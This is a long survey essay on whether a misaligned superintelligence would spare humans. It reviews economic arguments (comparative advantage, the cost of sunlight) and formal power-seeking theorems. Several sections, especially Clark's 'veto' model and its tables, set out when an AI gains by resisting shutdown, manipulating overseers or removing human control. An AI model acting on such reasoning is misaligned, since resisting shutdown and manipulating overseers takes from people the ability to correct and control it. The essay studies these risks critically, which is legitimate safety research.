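European colonists and the native nations of North America traded on a large scale. Colonists bought furs and deerskins, and for a time Massachusetts accepted wampum, the shell beads that native communities made, as legal money. The two sides could talk, sign treaties and extend credit, and the colonists had no cheaper source of beaver pelts. But the native nations lacked secure ownership of their land. They bargained best while France and Britain both wanted them as allies. Once settlers wanted the land more than the furs, the gains from trade did not protect it. Yudkowsky made the same point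 in 2024, writing that the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily more profitable than the land they lived on. In some colonial cases, conquerors took the land and then forced its inhabitants to work it.

With ants, the main obstacle is that neither side can make an offer. Grace added that force would not get people most of what ants could provide. For example, killing a colony would let someone take its crumbs but would not get a pipe cleaned. She thinks people who see theft as an easy substitute for trade are imagining a swap of existing things, when in much of trade one party uses its abilities to create something new that the other needs. In the hamburger example, by contrast, the person has only a stock of energy, which the AI can use better. An AI that wanted something only people could do would have a reason to look after the people who did it until it could build a machine to do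 the job.

Even an AI that can talk to people would use time and energy to trade with them. It would have to explain the job, wait while someone did it at human speed, and check the result. A trade that saves 10 joules leaves the AI worse off if arranging it uses 11.

Of the three assumptions, secure ownership protects people most. Retired people contribute little labour and survive on property and pensions, not comparative advantage. If an AI could not take what people own, those with enough land and energy could live on them whether or not the AI wanted anything in return, and trade would make them richer. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* likewise concludes that trade adds to the comfort of people who already have guarantees but gives no extra security to those who lack them.

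### Whether limited computing would leave work for people

The best-known case that comparative advantage will keep supporting people is Noah Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024). Smith accepted that AI may one day be better than people at every task, but still thought it possible, perhaps likely, that most people would have well-paid jobs. He reasoned that AI needs computing power, which human brains and muscles do not. Computing power will always be finite, so using it for one job means not using it for another.

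In Smith's example, an AI using one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value in an hour by seeing patients, or $2,000 by doing electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in an hour of seeing patients. If the AI does the engineering and the doctor sees patients, the total is $2,200. Moving the AI to seeing patients would reduce the total to $1,000 plus whatever the doctor could produce in another job. So the doctor keeps seeing patients, even though the AI is five times as productive at it.

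Engineers often reply that computing will become too cheap for this to matter. Smith answers that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for its AI, so the opportunity cost of using it would keep rising. The doctor would always have a comparative advantage in something, as he says, but that doesn't determine how much patients would pay her. Suppose an hour with the AI doctor takes one unit of computing, and manufacturers can supply extra units for $50 each and keep building until no further use is worth more than that. The hour then costs $50. If five hours with the human doctor are worth one with the AI, she can charge at most $10 an hour, and if computing falls to $5 a unit, she can charge at most $1. *Why I'm worried about job loss* likewise argues that wages can collapse even if people keep a comparative advantage.

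Smith's argument therefore holds only if computing stays expensive, and he has some evidence that it might. Under Rock's law, a rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, while energy prices have changed little over the long run. This suggests that something other than energy limits how much computing people can build. But the rule describes factories that people design and run, and a superintelligence might find a cheaper way to make chips. The results of research on wages under full automation, which a later section covers, depend on how quickly machines can make more machines.

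Smith makes an exception for energy. Computing power limits only AI, but people and AI both need energy, and he accepts that owners of AI might bid up its price until most people could not afford fuel or even food. He thinks something similar happened to horses, which lost out when city land and the time of the people who cared for them became more valuable for other purposes. It has happened to people too. Smith cites the farms that take most of the Colorado River's water, sometimes leaving nearby households short, and the cash crops that may have worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late 1800s. In both cases, distant buyers outbid the people who lived there.

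He expects governments to prevent the worst outcomes by taxing the owners of AI or limiting its use of resources. When he reposted the essay on his blog, Noahpinion, two years later, he emphasised this point more, describing the essay as an argument for some legal limit on the land and energy data centres use.

In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, the software entrepreneur Steve Newman pointed out that Smith had moved from one argument to another. Smith began with an economic principle that would keep people in work and ended with the expectation that voters would not let everyone starve. Newman also doubted the economic argument. Many jobs use up something valuable, and a worker who wastes it may not be worth hiring even for free. A hospital with one donor kidney would not choose a surgeon who loses more patients just because that surgeon charges less. In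 other jobs, an AI could finish the work before its user could explain it to a person. And the jobs in which people had an advantage might change faster than anyone could retrain.

Some of Smith's readers answered that a society rich enough to have these problems could easily support people who do not work. That is probably true if people still control the wealth. Smith openly assumes that they do, and he lists among his worries that AI might come to own its own means of production. He may well be right about AI that belongs to people and obeys their governments, but no government could tax a misaligned superintelligence that had already taken over.

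### Whether taking costs more than trading

People could still be safe if a superintelligence would lose more than it gained by taking their resources. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at the forecasting group Epoch AI, argued in 2024 that this is usually why unequal parties stay at peace. Billionaires pay their workers, and countries with tiny armies, or none, mostly live undisturbed beside much stronger neighbours. Social scientists usually explain such peace by pointing out that war is wasteful and uncertain, so both sides can usually find a compromise they prefer to fighting. Barnett thought generosity had little to do with it. He also expected AIs to develop within an existing system of law and property, where they could get rich without overthrowing anyone. A later section covers proposals to give AIs legal rights on this basis.

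*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* had already explained why the comparison with countries might fail. No country is thousands of times more productive than another at everything. Most of a country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which an invasion damages. Governments also avoid risks, rarely plan far ahead, and have to persuade their citizens. A superintelligence that wanted sunlight and land would find both in good condition after a war and would have no citizens to persuade. The comparison works better for an AI in its early years, which would still depend on the factories it was fighting over.

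Barnett accepted that if an AI lost nothing by killing people, any benefit would make it worthwhile. His critics replied that it could lose almost nothing. Yudkowsky often describes a scenario in which an AI secretly builds microscopic weapons that kill everyone before anyone can respond. Other critics imagined many AIs that had grown rich within the law. By then the AIs would be producing everything while people lived on rents and taxes, so the AIs would all gain if they could agree to stop paying. Barnett thought his critics were assuming a great deal about technology that nobody has built. But the further ahead the AIs plan, the less likely moderate losses are to deter them, because the savings from not supporting people would continue for as long as the AIs did.

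Barnett also argued that an AI that does not need people has less reason to harm them. This is right about forced labour, because slaveholders captured people to make them work, and an AI with good robots would have no such motive. The argument is less reassuring about land. The theorem-prover of the previous section wants fields for its solar panels, and it has less reason to leave the people living there in place if it has no use for them.

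### The price of a little sunlight

A separate hope is that sparing people would use so few resources that a superintelligence wouldn't bother to displace them, since Earth is a small part of the solar system.

Yudkowsky answered this in 2024 with a comparison to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire. He imagined a superintelligence that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, an arrangement known as a Dyson sphere, and asked what it would give up by leaving a gap for Earth. The Sun shines in all directions, and Earth blocks only a tiny disc of that light. With Earth's radius at 6.4 million metres and its distance from the Sun at 150 billion metres, the fraction is

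π × (6.4 × 10⁶)² ÷ (4π × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

or about one part in 2.2 billion. Arnault's fortune was then about $170 billion, and the same fraction of it is $77. Yudkowsky's point was that Arnault will not send you $77 merely because he would never miss it. Nor could you count on trade to get it. Selling Arnault a biscuit for $77 would require that he wanted it that much and could not buy one more cheaply elsewhere, and people would face the same difficulty in selling a superintelligence $77 worth of anything.

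Critics objected that Arnault has given large sums to charity. They also argued that people would be asking to keep sunlight they already have, which is more like a founder asking for a tiny pension after a hostile takeover. Yudkowsky replied that he meant only that whether Arnault spends $77 on something depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, less than a hundred-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. An AI that wanted to keep people alive could therefore do so without resources from the rest of the solar system. An AI that did not want to would gain slightly by refusing, however much else it had.

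Besides leaving a gap in the collectors, the AI would have to shield Earth from their heat. As one reader noticed, the collectors would give off their used energy as heat, so Earth could receive about as much energy in infrared as it does in sunlight. By the previous section's calculation, that would be enough to heat its surface to nearly 70 °C. Shielding the planet would take more resources, but the total needed to spare it would still be small.

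The $77 figure is also for an AI that already uses the Sun's entire output. An AI whose industry was still confined to Earth could give up a large part of the resources within its reach by leaving people their farmland and power stations. Using those resources could get it off the planet sooner, so by sparing people it would mostly lose time.

### Whether slight concern would be enough

Nate Soares and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had argued about that delay in 2023. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that a completely indifferent AI would destroy all life that began on Earth. It could burn living things for fuel, and any it left would freeze once it enclosed the Sun or took it apart. It would also have a reason to remove people before they built a second superintelligence. He did not think trade would save people, because a capable enough AI could take them apart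 and make better trading partners from the pieces.

He estimated from memory that burning the living things on a square metre would release about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers there in a day. That is close to correct for land. Living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, and burning all of them would release roughly 2 × 10²² joules. The Sun gives off that much in about a twentieth of a millisecond. Soares answers such comparisons by saying that the AI can take both the Sun and the forests, so long as the forests yield more energy than it takes to harvest them. This is correct for a strictly indifferent agent, but some of the gains the argument depends on are small.

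Christiano addressed this point in a comment below the post. He guessed that killing people would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. He thought most of the gain would come from letting industry grow at full speed, which would wreck the climate. Keeping Earth liveable, he thought, would slow an AI down by something like a month, and a month is about a hundred-billionth of ten billion years. He also thought a very powerful AI could guard against human interference using less than a trillionth of its resources. Carl Shulman, a co-author of the Singularity Institute's 2010 summary, agreed with nearly all of this, and added that several superintelligent guards for every human would take few resources compared with feeding the humans.

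Christiano argued that if the stakes are that small, even a very weak preference about people would outweigh them. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting wildlife they will never see, treating fictional characters well, and respecting gods they do not believe in. He saw no plausible account of AI psychology that would make anyone confident an AI lacked even this much concern for the civilisation that built it. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at around 50 per cent, and thought society should strongly avoid a takeover.

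He thought war between rival AIs was a more likely danger than strict indifference. The AIs would seize human resources because a few days' lead could decide the war. A fairly weak AI might kill people while taking over, by carrying out threats or because it had no gentler way to make sure of winning. An AI might also have a particular goal that people stood in the way of, such as turning Earth into a data centre, or be impatient. Soares expected any war between AIs to be short because he thought one of them would soon have a decisive lead.

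Soares also replied that he had set out to explain what a wholly indifferent AI would do, not whether an AI would be wholly indifferent. He held that making an AI care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely. He also worried that an AI with a slight fondness for something like humanity might keep an improved copy and dispose of the original. He compared this to people who set out to preserve nature but might also want to end the suffering of wild animals, and would change nature a great deal in the process.

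The two continued the argument under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*. Soares argued there that wanting strange and different minds to flourish is a human value, which an AI would not acquire merely by being intelligent. Christiano agreed that such values are not automatic, but thought Soares had missed a more ordinary kind of kindness. He thought people care a little about what the weaker creatures they meet want for themselves, and estimated that humanity as a whole would give much more than a millionth of its resources to protecting those wishes. Soares conceded that if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying the wishes of existing weak agents "in precisely the right way", people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he thought there were many ways to define such kindness, and that most of them would not lead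 to that future.

*Niceness is unnatural* gives one reason real concern for others might have lasted among humans. People are fairly good at telling who cares about them and who only wants a deal, and those who do not care tend to fare worse. The same pressure could act on AI systems while developers can inspect them and decide which to keep. That pressure would disappear once an AI no longer needed anyone's trust, so it would help only if the resulting concern survived.

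Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reached a conclusion close to Christiano's in the organisation's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). He expected a takeover by misaligned AIs to kill a large fraction of humanity, but thought literal extinction was unlikely. He called the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative, and doubted that a moderate disagreement about the death toll should change what anyone does now. A commenter on Soares's post had earlier put the chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people at one in two, and the chance that it would kill everyone at one in three, before revising both downwards. Nobody has data that could settle such estimates, and people who take the danger of a takeover very seriously can disagree widely about whether anyone would survive one.

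### What the AI would have to value

The disagreement about slight concern is over which of two small numbers is larger. Suppose an AI gives a weight *w* to keeping people alive and well, and 1 − *w* to a goal it achieves in proportion to its share of the available resources. If sparing people means giving up a share *s* of those resources, the AI spares them when *w* is greater than (1 − *w*) × *s*. When both numbers are small, this is nearly the same as *w* being greater than *s*. By Yudkowsky's figure for the sunlight Earth needs, a weight of one part in two billion would be enough.

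Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a stronger assumption than that an AI would care very little about people. They have to assume that it would not care about people at all, that it would care so little that it would rather keep a billionth of its resources than spare them, or that it would care about some distorted version of people instead. They also rely on the open-ended goal discussed in the previous section, since an AI that needed only a few gigawatts would have no use for Earth's share of the sunlight.

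Christiano's argument requires an AI to have some slight concern for the people who actually exist and for what they want, though this need not amount to kindness in the ordinary sense. A wish for as many contented human minds as possible would not be enough, since an AI could satisfy it with fewer resources by running simulated minds on chips. The AI must also have no equally slight wish to be rid of people. Some of Christiano's critics feared that the same messy process that might produce kindness could also produce worse preferences, such as enjoying power over others, and leave people alive in conditions they would not choose. People have a slight concern for cattle, yet they have kept and slaughtered them in vast numbers.

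Even the right kind of concern for people has to be strong enough for the worst moment, because sparing them would take a larger share of an AI's resources at some times than at others. An AI that gave people a weight of one part in a million would spare them in peacetime, when doing so took a billionth of its resources, but not in a war with a rival AI if their farmland could supply a tenth of its power.

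## 2015–2026: formal models of resource-seeking and the philosophers' objections

Arguments about how little an AI would have to give up to spare people assume that it has some reason to take the resources they use. Omohundro and Bostrom defended that claim with examples, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares tried to prove it in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Benson-Tilsen was a doctoral student at Berkeley and an associate of Soares's institute. They described a simplified universe in which they could work out when an agent would leave a region alone.

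### A universe divided into regions

Each region of this universe is in some state, such as farmed or covered in solar panels. At every step the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. An action can use resources up, give them back or produce new ones. A resource can be anything that makes more actions possible, including a technology. After the last step the agent scores each region by its final state and adds up the scores. It always follows the plan with the highest total score.

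The agent is indifferent to a region if it gives the region the same score whatever happens there. It then acts in that region only to get resources for use in other regions. If people live there, this definition gives a precise meaning to indifference to human welfare.

Suppose the agent's plan takes nothing from the region, but the agent could also extract resources there using only resources the plan leaves idle, and get back everything it put in. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such extraction a "cheap lunch" and show that an indifferent agent can add it to the plan without lowering its score.

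So far, the agent has no reason not to strip the region. To prefer stripping it, the agent must also have a use for what it gains. In the summary that the philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, gives of the result, the agent strictly prefers to drain a region if it can get more value by moving the resources elsewhere. Let *U₀* be the highest total the agent can reach while taking nothing from the region, and *U₁* the highest it can reach with the extra resources. If

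*U₁* > *U₀*

then every best plan takes something from the region, because a plan that leaves it alone can score at most *U₀*.

The theorem-prover can serve as an example. (Benson-Tilsen and Soares mention that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined a similar machine, which uses up Earth to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis.) One region holds the theorem-prover's data centre, and it scores that region by the number of possible proofs it has checked. The other region is a farmed valley, to which it is indifferent. The theorem-prover has 100 units of energy, each check uses one unit, and there are two steps.

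If the AI leaves the valley alone, it can make 100 checks in the second step. If it instead spends 20 units in the first step on covering the fields with solar panels, they give it 50 units by the second, so it has 80 + 50 = 130 units and can make 130 checks. Only the final state counts, so the AI loses nothing by waiting to make its checks, and it takes the valley using units that would otherwise have sat idle in the first step.

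Small changes to the example alter that choice.

| Change to the example | Score if it leaves the valley | Score if it takes the valley | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 130 | Takes it |
| The data centre can use only 100 units | 100 | 100 | Either |
| People would destroy 35 units of its energy in resisting | 100 | 95 | Leaves it |
| People pay 40 units to be left alone | 140 | 130 | Accepts the payment |
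| The AI gives the inhabited valley a score of 5 | 105 | 130 | Takes it |
| The AI gives the inhabited valley a score of 40 | 140 | 130 | Leaves it |

Benson-Tilsen and Soares draw the same conclusions in general terms. They expect agents to trade only when they gain more from it than they would from force, and they warn that people may not be safe even from an agent that places some value on the region where they live.

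They also cite the physicist Frank Tipler, who thought resources were so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. But if the theorem-prover started with 100 million units, it would still take the valley, even though this would add less than a millionth to its score. The valley would still be safe if the AI gave it a score of just over 30 when inhabited. As the AI gains resources, that 30 becomes a smaller share of everything it values, which is why Christiano thought a very slight concern for people might be enough.

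The model has only one decision-maker. People are represented through the way the valley responds, so they cannot form alliances or prepare in advance. The agent also knows what every action will do and never makes a mistake. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged that their theorems were not mathematically difficult and would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument convincing.

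Thorstad objects that the model depends more on how the agent makes trade-offs than on any general usefulness of power. The agent strips the valley because its scores give no weight to the people there. The model shows that such an agent needs a positive reason to leave people alone, but it assumes the indifference.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to avoid assuming what the agent wants by asking what would be best for most of the goals it might have.

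Suppose an AI can either accept shutdown or stay on and settle permanently into making paperclips, proving theorems or planting trees. It is patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. If the rewards for the four end states are drawn at random from the same range, each state has the same chance of being the best, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

The result does not depend on that way of choosing rewards. Any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest number in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, it would be best in 99 per cent of the assignments.

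Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as roughly the average reward an agent could get by starting there, across all the goals it might have. In the notation of Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, it is

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V\**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V\**(*s*) is the total reward from the best course of action starting there. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. E means the average over possible goals. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient.

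If rewards are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, which is the average reward of a single end state. The state in which the AI is still on and has yet to choose has a power of 0.75, which is the average reward of the best of three end states. Shutdown scores as high as 0.5 because it satisfies some of the random goals.

The general theorems compare the sets of futures available from two states. If swapping the labels of some states turns one set into part of the other, the state with the larger set has at least as much power for most arrangements of rewards. Moving towards that state is also optimal at least as often as moving towards the other, provided the agent cannot reach either set by another route. "Most" refers to a count of rearrangements, not to the probability that an AI a company builds will resist being switched off.

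Turner and colleagues also conjectured, extrapolating from their results, that very patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of everyone around them. For people worried about displacement, this is the most important part of their work.

Later work relaxed the assumption that the agent always acts optimally. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a preprint discussed further below, describes two extensions. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli (2022) covered a broad class of decision-makers that engineers can redirect from one goal to another by changing a parameter. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023) argued that an agent that has learned some goal consistent with its training would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Turner has since warned that training with rewards does not necessarily produce a system that pursues reward, which makes it harder to apply theorems about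 reward to trained systems.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad's 2026 paper separates three claims that people often treat as one:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue so much of it that, if they succeed, they will permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

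Thorstad wants money because it would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Very few people try to take over the world, partly, he thinks, because most people find the prospect unappealing. Anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that an AI would want power and that nothing else it cared about would hold it back.

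The most common argument for this is that developers will probably build misaligned AI. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but even an AI that valued green tea slightly too much would count as misaligned. For a catastrophe, the AI must care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighs any harm to people.

Thorstad doubts that the usual evidence supports misalignment on this scale. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for having fewer unwatered tomatoes in view, and it put a bucket over its head. In another, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys began collecting keys for their own sake when it was put in a place with many keys. These programs were very simple, and Thorstad argues that a system trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge would be much less likely to make such mistakes. He also argues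 that training in a wider range of environments leaves fewer ways for a system's goals to go wrong.

He tried a well-known scenario on OpenAI's GPT-4o, asking whether it would give everyone on Earth tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a modern system would understand the instruction better than the machines in the older examples, but weaker evidence of what it would do if it had the power to act. An AI can know what people consider wrong without giving it much weight. A later section covers experiments on how AI systems behave when their goals conflict with human wishes.

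Thorstad first argues that Turner and colleagues' theorems do not show that an AI would want to disempower humanity. An AI that keeps its options open might avoid shutdown, but it could be keeping them open to help people or save whales. If it already wanted to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would make it harder to stop. Otherwise, someone would have to show that it needed to disempower people to keep its options open, and that it valued those options enough to do so.

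Thorstad also shows that the counting argument can produce an absurd result. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of states that the AI can move between but never leave, and in each of which it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 30 possible end states and there are three outside it, as in the example above, the same counting makes entering Dreamland best in 30 cases out of 33. If this were a sound prediction, engineers could make most AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland.

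The natural reply is that a sensible agent would treat all 30 states as much the same. Thorstad agrees, but points out that we can then learn little from shutdown being a single state. A defender could say that the AI's goal concerns the outside world, where every version of Dreamland produces the same number of paperclips. That seems right for a paperclip-maker, but it assumes something about what the AI values, which the theorems were supposed to avoid.

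Thorstad's last objection is that counting the ways to rearrange an agent's goals does not show which goals a real agent is likely to have. He could help an elderly woman across the road, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to assign those numbers to the four outcomes, 18 rank a crime highest, the same count as in the shutdown example. That does not mean he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because his upbringing and moral learning made some arrangements much more likely than others. He expects an AI's training to do the same.

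This is a strong objection to using the theorems as forecasts, but it does not show that training will work. Thorstad also sets a high standard by asking for a claim that covers a wide range of intelligent agents, when one sufficiently powerful agent of the wrong kind could be enough for a disaster.

### Random goals and near-absolute power

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the convergence thesis in *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft of the paper he published as *Instrumental Divergence*. He assumed that an agent's desires were random and asked which choices they would make more likely. He found that random desires bias the agent towards some choices but don't guarantee them. As Thorstad summarises the result, the agent is more likely to keep its options open, preserve its present desires and leave less to chance.

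Gallow found no general bias towards survival. He concluded that people should not give "better than even odds" to an agent with random desires choosing what promotes its survival. If such an agent makes a single choice between one outcome in which it survives and one in which it does not, it is as likely to prefer either. Survival has an advantage in the shutdown example only because the surviving agent can then choose among three further outcomes.

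Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, largely set Gallow's results aside because he mostly considers single decisions, whereas an AI that seized power would make a long series of them. This is a fair reply about survival and resources, which are useful mainly for what they let an agent do later. But it does not address another of Gallow's points, which Thorstad takes up: removing people from power might also close off options by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

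Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) models series of choices from the start. It assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The agent's goals are random in the sense that no outcome is favoured over another, no goal is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of probabilities for the possible outcomes.

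Tarsney proves that a random agent choosing between two positions is more likely than not to choose the one that offers everything the other does and something more. If that position also lets the agent do at least a little better than the other whatever its goal, the agent is practically certain to choose it. This gives some support to the usual claim that agents will tend to seek survival. Roughly, an agent that survives can always do nothing and get the same result as if someone had destroyed it, so surviving adds options without removing any.

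Real choices usually add some options and remove others. Tarsney shows that in such cases no single ranking by power can predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the others at a probability of 1/3 each. In the other, it can raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

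| What the agent wants | Expected utility if it can rule out one outcome | Expected utility if it can make one more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Any outcome except one (worth 0, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome (worth 1, 0, 0, 0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the outcome it dislikes, while one that is hard to please prefers to make its favourite more likely. Someone who does not know which kind of agent they face cannot say which position it would consider more powerful.

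The difficulty shrinks as the agent approaches absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. For an agent of this kind, nothing is better than absolute power, whatever its goal, and near-absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney adds that an agent might still not seek such power if it could already expect a very good result without it, or if the attempt would greatly set back its goal.

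How far the exceptions apply depends on what the agent can get without seizing power. Suppose complete success is worth 1 to an AI and a failed attempt to seize power is worth 0. If it can expect 0.9 by working within human society, it should attempt a takeover only if its chance of winning is above 90 per cent. If it can expect only 0.1, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. An AI with modest wants might therefore leave people in charge for a long time without caring about them. An AI that wants to use as much of the universe as possible would get far less than it wants from almost any arrangement with people.

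Tarsney wrote in response to Thorstad's earlier paper, but he also answers part of the later one. Thorstad asked why a general interest in power should become an interest in total power. Tarsney replies that the case for convergence is strongest for total power, so an AI with a good chance of getting it would need a definite reason to hold back. This makes the argument much more worrying for a superintelligence than for one capable system among many, where Tarsney thinks convergence may predict relatively little.

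He does not answer Thorstad's objection about where goals come from, and he says he has not shown that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to random. He also does not show that an agent must take power away from others. He imagines a group of friends ordering pizza, each willing to accept whatever toppings anyone else suggests, so that each has absolute power over the order and nobody has lost anything. People and an AI that wanted the same land would not be so accommodating, but whether the AI would want that land depends on its goals.

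Another objection, from the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, is that extreme power does not generally serve a goal better than moderate power would. A specialist AI might also do better by concentrating on its job. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, who discuss Sharadin's objection, reply that extreme power would serve many open-ended goals better, and that developers have strong commercial reasons to build agents with such goals. An AI that could do many things at once might also seek power alongside its main work, just as people look after their health even though drinking water does more to keep them alive.

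They reply similarly to the suggestion that an AI might have no consistent goal and act on a collection of habits. Training selects useful habits, and seeking power may be one of them. They also think an AI able to do all intellectual work could plan, and so would notice that power was useful. They claim only that the argument from convergence is credible, and say that establishing it would take extensive empirical evidence.

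Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also disagree with Thorstad about human nature. He thinks most people don't want to rule the world, while they find it plausible that many would take control if they could do so securely. Many rulers in history seized what they could, but people who try to become rulers are not a random sample of humanity.

### No drive to dominate

LeCun expects AI to stay subordinate because people set its goals, and he also claims that AI has no drive to dominate. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite a related view from the psychologist Steven Pinker and the biologist Mark Pagel, who saw no reason to expect AI systems to work against human values and get around the safeguards people set.

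Even if LeCun is right that AI would have no drive to dominate, that doesn't make people any safer. The theorem-prover that covers the valley with solar panels has no wish to rule anyone, and the formal models don't include such a wish.

LeCun's point about who sets the goals is more important. If engineers could make the theorem-prover give the inhabited valley a score of 40, it would leave the valley alone. But today's developers shape goals only indirectly, through training, so they could not write in that score. The developers of the agent that learned to collect keys set its reward, and it still learned a goal they did not want. His view therefore depends on developers becoming good at shaping goals, or at noticing and correcting bad ones while they still can.

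Who sets the AI's goals also matters. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that an AI that faithfully obeyed a small group could help that group dominate everyone else. Most people would then be unprotected even though the AI remained under human control.

### The human veto as a cost

People who can correct an AI can also prevent it from finishing what it is doing. Clark treats this power to intervene, which he calls the veto, as a cost to almost any goal. Suppose an AI could expect to achieve *X\** if nobody ever intervened. If the probability of intervention is *v*, and intervention would lose it *L* on average, it can expect

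*X\** − *vL*

If *X\** is 100, *v* is 10 per cent and *L* is 50, the AI can expect 95, which is five units less than it would get without the veto, whatever its goal. Clark's argument does not assume random goals, so it can avoid much of Gallow's criticism. But he accepts that having some incentive to weaken the veto does not show what an AI will do.

An AI could comply, make itself so useful that people would hesitate to intervene, try to influence them, or remove their ability to stop it. Removing that ability becomes less attractive if the attempt might fail, or if the AI would lose the electricity and maintenance that people provide. Suppose an attempt uses no resources, and that people shut the AI down for good if the attempt fails.

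| Circumstances | Expected result if it complies | Result if removal succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People supply nothing it needs | 95 | 100 | More than 95% |
| People supply inputs worth 3 units | 95 | 97 | About 98% or more |
| People supply inputs worth 30 units | 95 | 70 | Never worthwhile |
| People supply nothing it needs, and there is an 80% chance they will shut it down anyway | 20 | 100 | More than 20% |

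The threat of shutdown protects people best when an AI expects them to leave it running if it behaves well, because an AI that expects to be shut down whatever it does has much less to lose by resisting. Clark also warns that an AI could first make itself less dependent on people and harder to detect, and try to remove them only later. His calculation compares the choices available at one moment, so it cannot show how likely this strategy is.

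The calculation also leaves out what the AI could gain from people's land and energy. For an AI that no longer needed supplies from humans and had a use for the farmland, removing people could be worth far more than five units.

Clark limits the argument to what he calls settled agents, which see no value in being corrected. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had shown that an AI which is unsure of its goal can have an incentive to let people correct it. Suppose it gives its plan a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The plan has an expected value of −2, so on its own the AI would do nothing and get 0. If a person who knows whether the plan is good can switch the AI off, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so it has a reason to let that person keep the switch.

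If the person decides at random, leaving the switch with them is worth −1, and the AI would do better to stop on its own. The AI also has less reason to keep the switch if it can learn the same thing some other way. An AI that is certain of its goal but expects people to catch its mistakes can still value their oversight. All these reasons weaken as the AI becomes more competent and better informed, unless its goal still depends on what people actually decide.

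Clark's most unusual claim is that an AI that cares about human welfare might still manipulate the few people who can switch it off. It would not kill everyone, since that would defeat its purpose. He assumes that about 20,000 of the world's 8.1 billion people could switch it off, or about 2.5 in a million. If the AI simply adds up everyone's welfare, destroying all the welfare of those 20,000 would reduce the total by only that fraction, so manipulating them could be worthwhile for any larger gain to everyone else.

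The figure of 20,000 is an assumption, and the result depends on how the AI measures welfare. If people are worse off whenever they lose control over those who govern them, manipulating the overseers harms the whole population. The AI would also refrain if it considered manipulation wrong in itself, or thought the overseers might be right. Still, the example shows how an AI could have a reason to keep people alive and comfortable but no reason to leave them in charge.

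Clark tested whether current AI systems could work out the basic incentive. He gave eight models a short list of premises, including a fixed goal and overseers whose intervention had no corrective value. Six reached the expected conclusion in most attempts. This shows that the reasoning is easy to follow from those premises, but it isn't evidence that the models have such goals or would act on them.

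### What a proof would have to assume about training

Thorstad concludes that nobody can derive a catastrophic motive from almost no assumptions about the agent. A stronger proof would need to consider how likely training is to produce each possible goal, instead of just counting the goals. In the shutdown example, shutdown ranks first in 25 per cent of cases by counting. The true figure might be 99 per cent if developers successfully train for shutdown, or almost zero if they accidentally reward persistence.

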